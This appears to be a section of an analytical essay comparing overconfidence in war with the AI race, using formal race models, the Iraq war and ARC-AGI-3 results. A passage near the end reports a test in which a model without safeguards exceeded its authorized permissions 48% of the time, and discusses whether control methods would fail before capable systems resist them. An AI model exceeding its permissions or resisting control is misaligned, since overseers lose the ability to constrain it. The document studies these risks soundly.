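The gains of an AI race spread widely through spillovers, and the losses could spread just as widely if people lost control of a superintelligent system. The harm might reach every country, including those that never tried to build such a system, whereas in most wars the losing side suffers much more than countries that stayed out. No such catastrophe has happened, so researchers study it with formal models, which are simplified contests with explicit rules. In a 2011 simulation of war, a defeat harms only the loser, while in a 2026 model of the AI race, a failure harms both competitors.

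### Fifty states on a grid

Johnson and colleagues built their 2011 simulation to test whether overconfidence could help a state survive. It divides a 30-by-30 grid of provinces among 50 states. Every state has a capital and starts with 10 units of resources per province. Each state also multiplies its own resources by a confidence factor, α, when judging its strength, so a state with 100 units and an α of 2 believes it has 200. All states see their rivals' true strength, because people tend to overrate themselves but not others. The starting values of α are random with a median of 1, so the population begins without an overall bias.

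The simulation then repeats five steps.

1. Each state collects one unit of resources from each of its provinces.
2. It estimates its chance of beating each neighbor and attacks the one it is most likely to beat, as long as that chance is above the attack threshold, normally 50%.
3. A state fighting several neighbors divides its resources among them according to their size.
4. Chance decides each war, with odds that depend on the true resources each side commits. Equal resources give each side a 50% chance.
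5. The winner takes one province from the loser. If a state loses its capital, its remaining provinces become independent and inherit its α.

Suppose a state has 100 units and its weakest neighbor has 150. If α is 1, the state sees that it has 40% of their combined resources and doesn't attack. If α is 2, it thinks it has 200 of 350 units, or 57%, so it attacks its stronger neighbor.

Overconfident states took over, even though they fight extra wars like this one and tend to lose them. The researchers tried all 162 combinations of several grid sizes, starting numbers of states and other settings. The median α at the end was above 1 in every case, ranging from 1.05 to 3.09. However, states with extremely high confidence did badly.

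The main reason is what Johnson and colleagues call the lottery effect. Many overconfident states destroy themselves, but a few win several wars in a row by luck. Each victory brings a province that adds resources for the next war, so these states become hard to beat. Unbiased and underconfident states fight more of their wars after a stronger neighbor attacks them, and they gradually lose land. Overconfident states also benefit from attacking weak targets that are already fighting someone else.

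The benefit of overconfidence also depends on the attack threshold. If states attack only when their odds are much better than even, those that judge themselves accurately pass up wars they would probably win, and overconfidence helps even more. If they are willing to attack at worse than even odds, underconfident states do best.

The important assumption for the comparison with AI is that a defeated state loses a province and no one else loses anything. When the researchers made fighting destroy resources on both sides, the advantage of overconfidence shrank as the damage grew. Because wars have become more destructive, they don't claim that overconfidence still helps states.

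The simulation offers a possible explanation for step 1 of the inference, in which leaders are overconfident because bold states survived. It shows how a winner can have both a long record of success and poor judgment, but it is not evidence that history worked this way, since the researchers chose the rules. A failed AI product mostly hurts the company that made it, so today's leading developers may likewise include some that made bad bets and got lucky. Their past success would then be a poor guide to how well they judge the risk of losing control.

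### A failure that ends the contest

If 20 states each start a war with a 95% chance of winning, on average 19 win and one loses. Now suppose 20 developers each release a system with a 95% chance of staying under control, and a single failure would ruin them all. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody fails is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If even one fails, the successful developers lose their gains too, so nobody benefits from the lottery effect.

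The size of the loss also determines how good the odds need to be. Take a developer that is certain to be first. A safe victory is worth 1, a catastrophe costs C, and staying out is worth 0. If s is the chance that the system is safe, racing pays when

s − (1 − s)C > 0, or C < s ÷ (1 − s)

At 85% safety, the limit on C is about 5.7. At 95% it is 19.

Suppose C is 10. A developer that believes its system is 95% safe expects a gain of 0.95 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45. If the true figure is 85%, the expected result is 0.85 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65, so an error of 10 points makes an expected loss look like a gain. A war leader who would lose as much from defeat as he would gain from victory has a C of 1, so attacking has a positive expected result whenever his chance of winning is above 50%. That remains true if he believes his chance is 95% when it is actually 85%. Developers may easily make errors of this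 size, since the security officials' survey found much larger ones.

C is the loss as the developer counts it. A company that cares little about harm to others will use a smaller C and accept worse odds. That is reckless, but it isn't overconfidence, because the company may have estimated the risk correctly.

States can watch others lose wars, even if they seldom learn from them, but nobody can learn from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Developers who look back on earlier systems will never find one, because they would not have survived it. The absence of such a catastrophe may therefore be less reassuring than it seems.

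### Two states that can race or pause

The simple example leaves out the rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026 that has not gone through peer review, includes one. In its model, two states compete to build superintelligence, and each decides whether to race or pause. Four numbers describe their situation:

- Δ, the capability gap, is the front-runner's lead. It is 0 if the states are level.
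- W, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C, the cost of uncontrolled AI, falls on both states. It can be greater than 1, meaning that a catastrophe costs more than a safe victory is worth.
- σ stands for technological uncertainty. When it is low, even a small lead is decisive.

A state that pauses takes every precaution and has a safety level, s, of 1. A state that races has an s of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner's chance of winning is

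P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Racing against a rival that pauses brings a boost, B = (1 − s) ÷ σ, and raises a state's chance to

P ÷ (P + (1 − P)e^(−B))

where P is now that state's own chance without the boost. If σ is 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that is level with its rival raises its chance from 50% to 82%. The expected payoff for state i against rival j is

P(i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

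Suppose the states are level and the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), which is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 1.6. If the rival is racing, pausing is better only when C is above about 8.9.

The general limits come from the paper's appendix. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A state should pause against a rival that pauses when

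C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

It should pause against a rival that races when

C ≥ [sW ÷ (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

These limits produce four situations. The table gives the values of C for each when W is 1 and σ is 0.1, first for two evenly matched states and then for a front-runner with an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice (Δ = 0.2).

| Situation | What the states do | C if they are level | C with an 88% front-runner |
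|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Front-runner pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

In Preemption, each state races although both would be better off if neither did. In Subversion, the front-runner can pause because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because this is its best chance of catching up. If the front-runner has an 88% chance of winning, the laggard's sprint cuts that to 62%. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.38 × 15%, or about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument that a state with a healthy lead can give up some of it for safety.

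Spillovers also make a pause easier. If W falls to 0.7 because the loser shares in the gains, two states that are level could agree to pause once C is above 0.8, and both would pause without needing to trust each other once C is above 5.9.

### How much trust a pause needs

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also think that trust is the main problem. They argue that if superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, as supporters of a race assume, both countries should prefer that neither builds it. In their view, trying to build it could provoke a war, and losing control of something so powerful would threaten the country that built it. Even success could put so much power in a few hands that democracy would not survive at home.

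In a trust dilemma, each country does best by holding back if its rival holds back, and by racing if its rival races. In one example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does.

With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine. If q is that chance, the expected payoff is 10q for holding back and 2q + (1 − q) for racing, and the two are equal at q = 1/9. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections would not have to be perfect for an agreement to hold.

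That conclusion depends on how bad the dangers are. In the 2026 model with two level states, W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a state would need to be 79% sure that its rival will pause if C is 2, but only 20% sure if C is 5. A government that underestimates the damage from losing control could therefore reject an agreement it would otherwise accept. If it puts C at 1 when it is really 5, it will think it is in Preemption and see no point in negotiating.

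### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

An earlier model shows that a race can be very dangerous even if nobody in it is overconfident. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system is safe with probability s, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing. The model also includes enmity, a measure of how much the teams dislike losing to each other. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

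Suppose two teams have maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, the risk is 33%. If each knows both capabilities, the risk is 42%. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut precautions, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. Adding teams can also increase the risk, which is 60% with five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability.

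Ignorance is always safest in this model, but full information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and cutting precautions greatly increases speed.

In Fearon's theory, hidden information helps cause wars. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, better information about a rival can make a team less careful, even though every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking. Intelligence about rivals might therefore correct a government's overconfidence about being first and still make it more willing to risk losing control.

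### The least cautious developer

When one failure harms everyone, the developer most willing to go ahead sets the risk for all the others. Rendall and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, a term from an earlier philosophy paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In it, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered people who all want only the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone. They showed that if each relies on their own judgment, somebody will take the step more often than is best.

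Suppose C is 10, so that going ahead makes sense only if the chance of safety is above 91%, and the true chance is 85%. Each developer makes an honest estimate that has a 10% chance of coming out above 91%, which would lead it to go ahead wrongly. If five developers make independent estimates, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead, and with 20 the chance is 88%. Real developers read the same research and run similar tests, so their errors probably overlap. The number of developers then matters less, but they could all be wrong together.

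Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that auctions have a similar problem. The winner may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A sensible bidder can allow for this by bidding lower. Similarly, a developer can ask why more cautious rivals have held back.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support the principle of conformity that Bostrom and colleagues propose as a remedy, and notes that they concede this. The objection is good for many kinds of independent action, such as publishing a mistaken theory, which others can correct. But nobody could have recorded a catastrophe that left no survivors, so history is a poor guide to that kind of mistake.

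In a 2023 article for TIME, Katja Grace compares AI development to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person fears that Bob will run and thinks, "I can sprint more carefully than Bob." If the ice breaks, they all fall in. Grace argues that moving slowly could be the best choice even for a selfish person, depending on how much safer it is and how the others respond.

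The runner's reasoning is also common among AI developers, according to Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He reads statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as claims that their companies should lead because others would be less safe. In his model, a developer that believes this has an extra reason to go first, worth

C × (own chance of safety − rival's chance of safety)

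If C is 10 and a developer puts its own chance of safety at 90% and its rival's at 80%, the extra reason is worth 1, as much as the whole prize in the earlier examples. If the rival is in fact just as careful, the extra reason is worth nothing. Some developers may be safer than their rivals, but if two developers each think they are the safer one, at least one is wrong, just as two states can't both be right to expect victory. The overconfident states on the 2011 grid have the same kind of bias, since they overrate themselves but see their rivals accurately.

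### Whether states would race despite the danger

Tan argues that even a large potential catastrophe won't make states cautious, because the harm falls on a state whether it goes first or second. In his model, if the winner takes everything and developing the system costs I, going first is worth s − (1 − s)C − I, and coming second is worth −(1 − s)C. The expected harm from catastrophe, (1 − s)C, appears in both and cancels out. If s is 85%, C is 10 and I is 0.1, going first is worth −0.75 and coming second is worth −1.5, so each state tries to go first despite expecting a net loss. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the suicide region, and it grows as C increases. An article from the Lowy Institute makes the same argument, noting that in an ordinary market nobody would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding.

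The argument assumes that someone will go ahead and that the risk is the same whoever does. In the example, both states would be better off, with a payoff of zero, if neither built the system. Tan replies that the race has already started, so a state has to treat its rival's progress as given. He contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which cooperation can last if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first. That model describes the choice before a race begins.

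In the 2026 preprint's model, the possibility of catastrophe still affects whether a state should pause when its rival is racing. A state that pauses from a level position still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, its system is safe. Pausing therefore cuts the risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, which is worth doing if C is high enough. Whether danger deters a state depends largely on whether holding back reduces the danger.

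Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the risk of shared catastrophe doesn't stop a government from racing. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. Racing therefore looks like the smaller risk. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity.

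If Tan is right, entering the race is weak evidence that a developer is overconfident, because a developer with an accurate and pessimistic estimate would enter too. A public claim to win safely is stronger evidence, because if the chance of safety is 85%, an honest leader would have to admit to a 15% chance of catastrophe.

Sharing the prize would reduce the pressure to go first, but the runner-up's share might have to be large. Under Tan's formula, with the numbers above, the runner-up would have to receive about 48% of the prize before states would wait as long as their joint interest requires. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, are more hopeful. They extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues to include a commitment to donate part of any enormous profits, and find that this commitment can make developers safer and better off. It works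 only if rivals believe the winner will honor it.

### How much the results depend on their assumptions

The 15% risk from racing in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is a judgment based on surveys of experts. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. These answers make 15% plausible, but they don't measure how much of the risk a pause would remove.

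Lowering the risk from racing to 5% widens both the range of C in which two level states race and the range in which both pause. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, they race when C is below 2.9, up from 1.6, and both pause when it is above 5.2, down from 8.9. The lower risk makes racing alone more attractive, but it also makes it easier to pause while the rival races. This happens because the model ties speed to danger, so a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. In reality, a developer might speed up by buying more chips without cutting any precautions.

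The model also makes pausing look better than it may be. A state that pauses takes no risk. One of the two states always builds superintelligence, because their chances of winning add up to 100%. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it affects only who wins. The model therefore has no outcome in which superintelligence is impossible and a state that paused has given up nothing.

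The model includes only two states, while dozens of organizations have AGI projects. According to the paper, this choice is reasonable because few countries have enough chips and talent, but more competitors would probably make a pause harder. The modeled race also ends when one state succeeds, although in reality a loser could build its own system later and add another risk.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that sharing the loss matters so much. In its model, developers who ignore safety work faster but may suffer a setback, and developers tend to copy whoever does best. If ignoring safety makes work 1.5 times as fast and the prize is close, everyone is better off being safe once the chance of a setback is above 33%, but safe behavior spreads only once that chance is above 78%. Han and colleagues report the same results when a setback harms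 other developers too. But developers in the model can still learn from each other and compete again after a setback. This suggests that a shared loss changes the contest most when it is also final.

Governments may also come to see the danger differently. The 2026 preprint argues that they increasingly regard a loss of control as harmful. It cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, the declaration 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the AI safety institutes several countries have since set up. Much of this evidence is older than the American AI Action Plan, which made winning the race the goal. The polls the preprint cites are also hard to interpret, because people may worry more about AI if they think a catastrophe is more likely, even if they don't think it would be worse.

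Johnson and colleagues observe that leaders often don't suffer from the wars they start, though they tend to enjoy the spoils. An AI executive could not expect to escape a catastrophe that reached everyone, so the incentives are less lopsided than in war, and the executive has more reason to estimate the risk honestly. The difference may be small in practice, because executives who expect a rival to go ahead anyway will see little personal safety in holding back, and their company would start losing sales immediately if they did.

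## Unclear endings in Iraq and in the AI race

A catastrophe that affected everyone would end the AI race, but competitors don't agree on what would count as winning it. Wars, by contrast, often have a recognizable end. Argentina's military government seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, expecting Britain to accept the loss. The Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June, and anyone who had forecast the outcome could then compare the forecast with the result.

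### How fighting changes forecasts

In the bargaining theory of war, two states can't settle when their mutual optimism is greater than the combined cost of fighting. Battles can reduce that optimism. Suppose two states each give themselves an 80% chance of victory and expect the fighting to cost them a combined 40% of the prize. Their mutual optimism is 60%, so no division suits both. After a few defeats, one of them lowers its estimate to 55%. Mutual optimism falls to 35%, and a settlement becomes possible.

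Both states in this example still think they would probably win. Slantchev (2003) argues in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* that a war can end without either side expecting defeat. In his model, two states take turns proposing a division, and they fight a battle over a single objective whenever one rejects an offer. A state that captures every objective takes everything. If both know the odds of winning each battle, they settle without fighting. If one doesn't know the odds, it learns about them from the battles and from the other side's offers. An enemy can't fake a victory the way it can bluff in negotiations, though luck also affects who wins a battle.

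Suppose a state thinks its enemy is equally likely to be strong, winning 70% of battles, or weak, winning 30%. If the state loses three battles in a row, the chance that the enemy is strong rises from 50% to

0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

If it loses three battles out of five, the chance rises only to 70%.

Slantchev (2006) later corrected a mistake in his proof that fighting in the model can last just long enough to reveal the hidden information. Most wars last less than six months, but some go on for years, and it is hard to see why anyone would need years of stalemate to learn who is stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers this a major weakness of explanations based on information. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, reply with a model in which wars can last quite a long time even when the two sides can exchange offers frequently, provided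 the hidden information is about military strength.

Reiter (2009) adds in *How Wars End* that a state may keep fighting until it can annex its enemy or replace the enemy's government because it fears the enemy would break a peace agreement. Reiter counts about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 as ending this way. In a review of the book, Slantchev asks why most wars end without total victory if it is the only sure way to prevent broken promises.

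The same review covers a book by Elizabeth Stanley, who blames long wars on domestic politics. Some leaders benefit from a war and don't want it to end, some get bad information, and some want to stop but can't. The first two problems correspond to lopsided incentives and weak feedback, so these sources of overconfidence can persist through much of the fighting.

### Iraq after the victory speech

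On 7 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said the war could last six days or six weeks and he doubted it would last six months. Vice President Dick Cheney predicted on 16 March that Iraqis would greet the Americans as liberators. When the Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told the Senate that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers, Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, called the figure "wildly off the mark". The White House budget director had estimated that a war would cost $50 to $60 billion.

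Baghdad fell in three weeks. On 1 May, President Bush stood on an aircraft carrier in front of a banner reading "Mission Accomplished" and announced that major combat operations had ended. He said that the United States and its allies had prevailed in the battle of Iraq, but that difficult work remained.

About 140 American troops had died by then. The total was nearly 4,500 when the last units left in December 2011, so about 97% of the deaths came after the speech. The organization Iraq Body Count has documented more than 100,000 violent deaths of Iraqi civilians in those years. The Congressional Research Service put the cost to the United States at $815 billion through 2014, roughly 14 to 16 times the budget director's estimate. American forces returned in 2014 to fight the Islamic State.

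Whether Rumsfeld was right depends on when the war ended. If it ended with the speech on 1 May, it lasted exactly six weeks from the invasion on 20 March, which is one of the lengths he had suggested. If it ended with the withdrawal in 2011, it lasted almost nine years. A forecast that gave a 90% chance of the war being over within six months would get an excellent Brier score of 0.01 with the first ending and a terrible 0.81 with the second (lower is better).

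The winner is also in dispute. According to the US Army's 2019 history of the war, Iran appeared to be the only victor. By Reiter's definition, the United States won the most complete kind of victory in 2003, because it replaced the enemy government. But the old government never signed a surrender, and once it was gone, nobody could make peace on behalf of the people who were still fighting or soon would be.

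The unclear ending delayed the correction of official forecasts but didn't prevent it. In May 2005 Cheney said the insurgency was in its "last throes". In January 2007, after a very violent year, Bush called the situation unacceptable and sent more than 20,000 additional troops. This was three years and eight months after his May 2003 speech, whereas Russia had to give up its plan for Kyiv within weeks. The optimistic account finally became impossible to maintain because of a steady count of casualties, which didn't require anyone to agree on when the war had ended.

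Wars can therefore also lack a clear end, so they differ from the AI race in this respect only by degree. It is more useful to compare whether failure is visible while each is under way.

### What American officials mean by winning

In the preamble to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), President Trump calls on the United States to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". This goal has no end point because it includes maintaining dominance, which a country could still lose after achieving it.

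The plan's introduction, which CNAS (2025) quotes, compares the effort to the space race that America won. That race had an unusually clear end because President Kennedy chose one in 1961, when he proposed landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. Two astronauts landed there in 1969. The Soviet Union had already launched the first satellite and put the first person into orbit, and would have won if either had been the goal. Officials have announced an AI race without defining its end. As Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) points out, the industry's usual goal is AI that is smarter than people, and no two companies define "smart" the same way.

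Officials have since offered some definitions. David Sacks, who was advising Trump on AI, said he would define winning as the whole world consolidating around American technology, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said "the metric is market share", which Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) notes is difficult to calculate. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, said in an interview that winning is about adoption, meaning which technologies people around the world actually use, as Bizz Buzz reports. This fits his February speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), which called complete self-sufficiency in AI unrealistic for any country and promoted an American export program.

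Sacks has come closest to a testable definition of winning. According to MeriTalk, he said it would count as winning if American technology made up 80% of the world's computing power for AI in five years. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* quotes a different version, in which America wins if 80% of the world uses its technology and loses if 80% uses China's. The two versions can give different results. For example, a data center in Brazil that runs a free Chinese model on American chips counts for America in the first version, and for both countries or neither in the second. The second version also produces no winner or loser if neither country reaches 80%.

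Market share is still a much better target than dominance, because people would notice if it fell. But it measures only part of what winning safely requires. A country could supply 80% of the world's AI and be unable to control those systems, in which case its large share would make a failure worse.

The vaguer language was still in use in January 2026, when Sacks said he worried that America could lose the race if the states passed 1,200 different AI laws (Fortune, 2026). Without a definition of losing, no later event could show that the worry was mistaken, because even if the laws passed and American companies stayed ahead, he could say the loss was still to come.

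### GPT-6 Astra and the meaning of AGI

A race to AGI would have a finish line if people could agree on when someone had built it. In September 2026, they had an unusually good opportunity to try to reach that agreement.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, and people can solve all of the games. The nonprofit ARC Prize designed them to measure how far current AI is from AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

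ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's new model, Astra, scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness lets Astra keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations to fit its context window.

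OpenAI had been arguing for the second approach since the summer. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. With OpenAI's harness, the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

OpenAI's harness is arguably the fairer comparison with a human player, because people remember their own thoughts between moves. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. Many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement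 over Sol.

The choice of harness doesn't settle whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize declined to call it AGI despite its 99.9% score, mainly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of the real world has neither. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not be proof of AGI, so it didn't change its standard afterward. Astra's efficiency supports calling it AGI for those who define AGI as learning new tasks as quickly as a person, since with the Provider Adapter it needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. But these results don't settle the question for those who think AGI must also handle open-ended work.

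Even if people generally agreed that Astra was AGI, the race would not end the way a war ends with a surrender. A company that builds AGI second can still sell it, and a government that comes second still has reasons to want its own.

### Whether a decisive advantage would end the race

A decisive advantage would clearly end an AI race, because the losers could no longer catch up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for expecting such an advantage, then argue against it. They think a decisive advantage is the only goal that makes AI competition a race. They point out that nobody speaks of a GDP race, because no amount of GDP would make a country the winner.

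The case starts with AI systems that do AI research. Each generation helps build a better one, which speeds up the next, and Bostrom and later writers such as Aschenbrenner think the resulting "intelligence explosion" could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Suppose a rival is four months behind, and AI research becomes ten times as fast once AI can do it. In the four months before the rival reaches that point, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old speed. It could then use millions of AI workers to expand its economy and design new weapons. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* lists some proposed weapons, including a cyberattack that completely disarms an enemy and sensors that locate all its nuclear forces.

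The rival in this example is still only four months behind in calendar time. If its research speeds up in the same way, in four months it will have everything the leader has now. The leader therefore has to turn its discoveries into usable power within that time.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who wrote the triple-risk paper with Rendall, doubt that any single step in AI capability would be enough for one side to dominate its rival. Very advanced AI might dominate a rival with today's systems, but not one that is slightly behind. They also expect leads to be hard to keep, because pushing the frontier may have diminishing returns and rivals can use distillation, theft or sabotage. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five can resist the most determined governments.

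Their reply to the intelligence explosion argument matters most for whether anyone can win safely. A decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the leading systems, and a sudden acceleration makes that harder. An intelligence explosion would make P(lasting benefit) high, but it would also tend to make P(control | first) low. Anyone confident that both are high needs a reason to think that control will keep up with the acceleration.

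Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't claim to have refuted the idea, and they acknowledge that companies may improve their security and that algorithmic progress may escape diminishing returns. In their illustration of the race, the payoff from racing while a rival holds back falls only from 4 to 3, which is also the payoff when neither country races.

Fearon makes a stronger objection in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so even a weak country that has them is very hard to conquer. North Korea's population is about 7% of America's and its economy is tiny, but the United States still can't safely invade it. An economy transformed by AI would not make such an invasion safe. The invader would need either a first strike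 that destroyed all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defense.

Fearon thinks both are unlikely. In a first strike, the attacker has to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles all at once, and the enemy can add decoys. If 100 weapons must be destroyed and the attempts are independent, a 99% chance of getting them all requires a success rate of about 99.99% against each. A missile defense could fail because an enemy can deliver bombs in other ways, such as smuggling them into the country in advance. New weapons also require manufacturing, training and thousands of small decisions before anyone can use them, and a leader with a short lead may not have enough time.

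His argument covers only states with well-protected nuclear forces, and he accepts that AI could help a country seize territory from states without them. He makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds on a large scale, though he considers this fanciful. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that are themselves a threat to security, and nuclear retaliation would be a poor deterrent against those. But a decisive advantage means dominating all rivals, and the country Americans most want to beat has nuclear weapons, so his objection still applies to that rival.

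After looking into the question, one reader commenting on *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimated a less than 10% chance that a lone superintelligent system would give its owner such an advantage. This is one person's judgment, but it seems closer to the evidence than the certainty that whoever builds superintelligence first will rule the world. If it is roughly right, the race most likely has no end, and whoever is ahead will have to keep working for the benefits of being ahead.

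The leader in an AI race might also be unable to tell whether it had a decisive advantage. Nobody can rehearse a first strike against a real nuclear arsenal, and Fearon argues that even a superintelligent system could not reliably estimate the odds of success. A government could wrongly believe it had won the AI race, just as governments misjudge their chances before wars, and it would discover the mistake by attacking.

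### Which forecasts get corrected

Forecasts of AI capabilities get frequent and sometimes embarrassing feedback. Before releasing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected that even an AI system able to solve the games would need many more actions than people do. Astra's results contradicted this within months, and ARC Prize reported the error itself. A company that repeatedly overestimates its next model will also learn this from the model's results. This feedback should make developers better at judging P(first) than generals are at judging their chances in a war.

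Developers can get feedback about their control of the AI systems that exist now. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and Astra never did. This is useful evidence of improvement, but the strength of a zero result depends on the number of trials. If a model commits no violations in 300 independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, it would commit about 10,000 violations in a million such tasks.

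It is harder to infer from such results how far more capable systems will behave. Suppose a developer sees a 70% chance that its methods will work at any level of capability and a 30% chance that they will fail once a system is able to resist them. If systems would behave well until then in either case, ten well-behaved generations give the developer no reason to raise its 70% estimate, though it will probably feel more confident.

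The outlook is better if methods that will eventually fail tend to fail visibly beforehand. If flawed methods have a 20% chance of producing a warning in each generation, the chance of ten generations without one is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Ten generations without a warning would then lower the chance that the methods are flawed from 30% to about 4%. How much developers can learn in advance depends on how gradually control fails and on whether they act on warnings. Some warnings have already appeared, which suggests that the methods are flawed but also that flaws can be detected early.

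Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that there can be no decisive evidence about how difficult the problem is before sufficiently capable systems exist. Supporters of racing argue similarly that safety researchers need advanced systems to study. Both can be right. Building such a system may be the only conclusive test of whether people can control it, but an overconfident developer that had not stopped earlier to look for warnings would discover its mistake too late to correct it.

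Success would not be conclusive either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the dangers to continue after the first AGI, because a later, more powerful system could be misaligned even if the first was not. A developer that said it had built AGI and kept it under control might be right, as Bush was when he said his forces had prevailed in the battle of Iraq, but the dangers could still continue.

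## Doubt and retreat in Japan in 1941 and at AI companies in 2026

The officials who planned the invasion of Iraq expected an easy success, which is the kind of confidence the inference assumes. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in December 1941 although some of them thought they would probably lose. Several heads of AI companies also say publicly that the technology they are building could end in catastrophe. If people often enter contests despite serious doubts, their decision to enter is weaker evidence that they are confident.

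### Why Japan attacked with poor odds

Japan went to war in China in 1937 expecting a quick victory, and four years later its army was still stuck there. The 1937 decision fits the usual picture of an overconfident initiator better than the 1941 decision does.

In July 1941 Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina, which put them within reach of the oil in the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt responded by embargoing American oil, on which Japan's economy depended. According to Alexander's *The Descent to Pearl Harbor*, army planners had concluded early that year that Japan had oil and munitions for two years. If a two-year stock is not replenished, waiting from August 1941 to December 1942 uses up two-thirds of it.

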